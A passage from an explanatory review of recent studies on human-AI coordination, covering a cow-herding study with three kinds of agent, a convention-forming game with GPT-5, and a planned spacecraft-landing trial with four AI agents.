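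People may also adapt to whatever partner they get. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 62 students herded virtual cows with one of three agents. One followed rules based on human behaviour, one had trained with copies of itself, and one had trained with the rule-based agent. The agents chose their targets differently, but the students' own choices and paths did not differ significantly overall between the three conditions. The researchers measured how closely people's play resembled that of human pairs, not how well the teams did. If people compensate for a poor partner, a trial can understate the differences between agents.

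In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), 109 people each played 50 rounds of a communication game with another person or with GPT-5. People formed conventions with each other, and so did copies of the model, but people did not form them with the model.

Simmons and colleagues plan a trial that would at least fill the gap left by the casino players who thought they could do better alone. They intend to have 100 people land a simulated spacecraft, both alone and with four kinds of AI agent. In the teams, one partner controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so both have to contribute. The researchers will also check whether agents that do well with simulated partners do well with people, which they say is rarely tested directly. The four agents differ in the partners they trained with, so the trial will not show how much a person gains from an agent that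 predicts their next choice.
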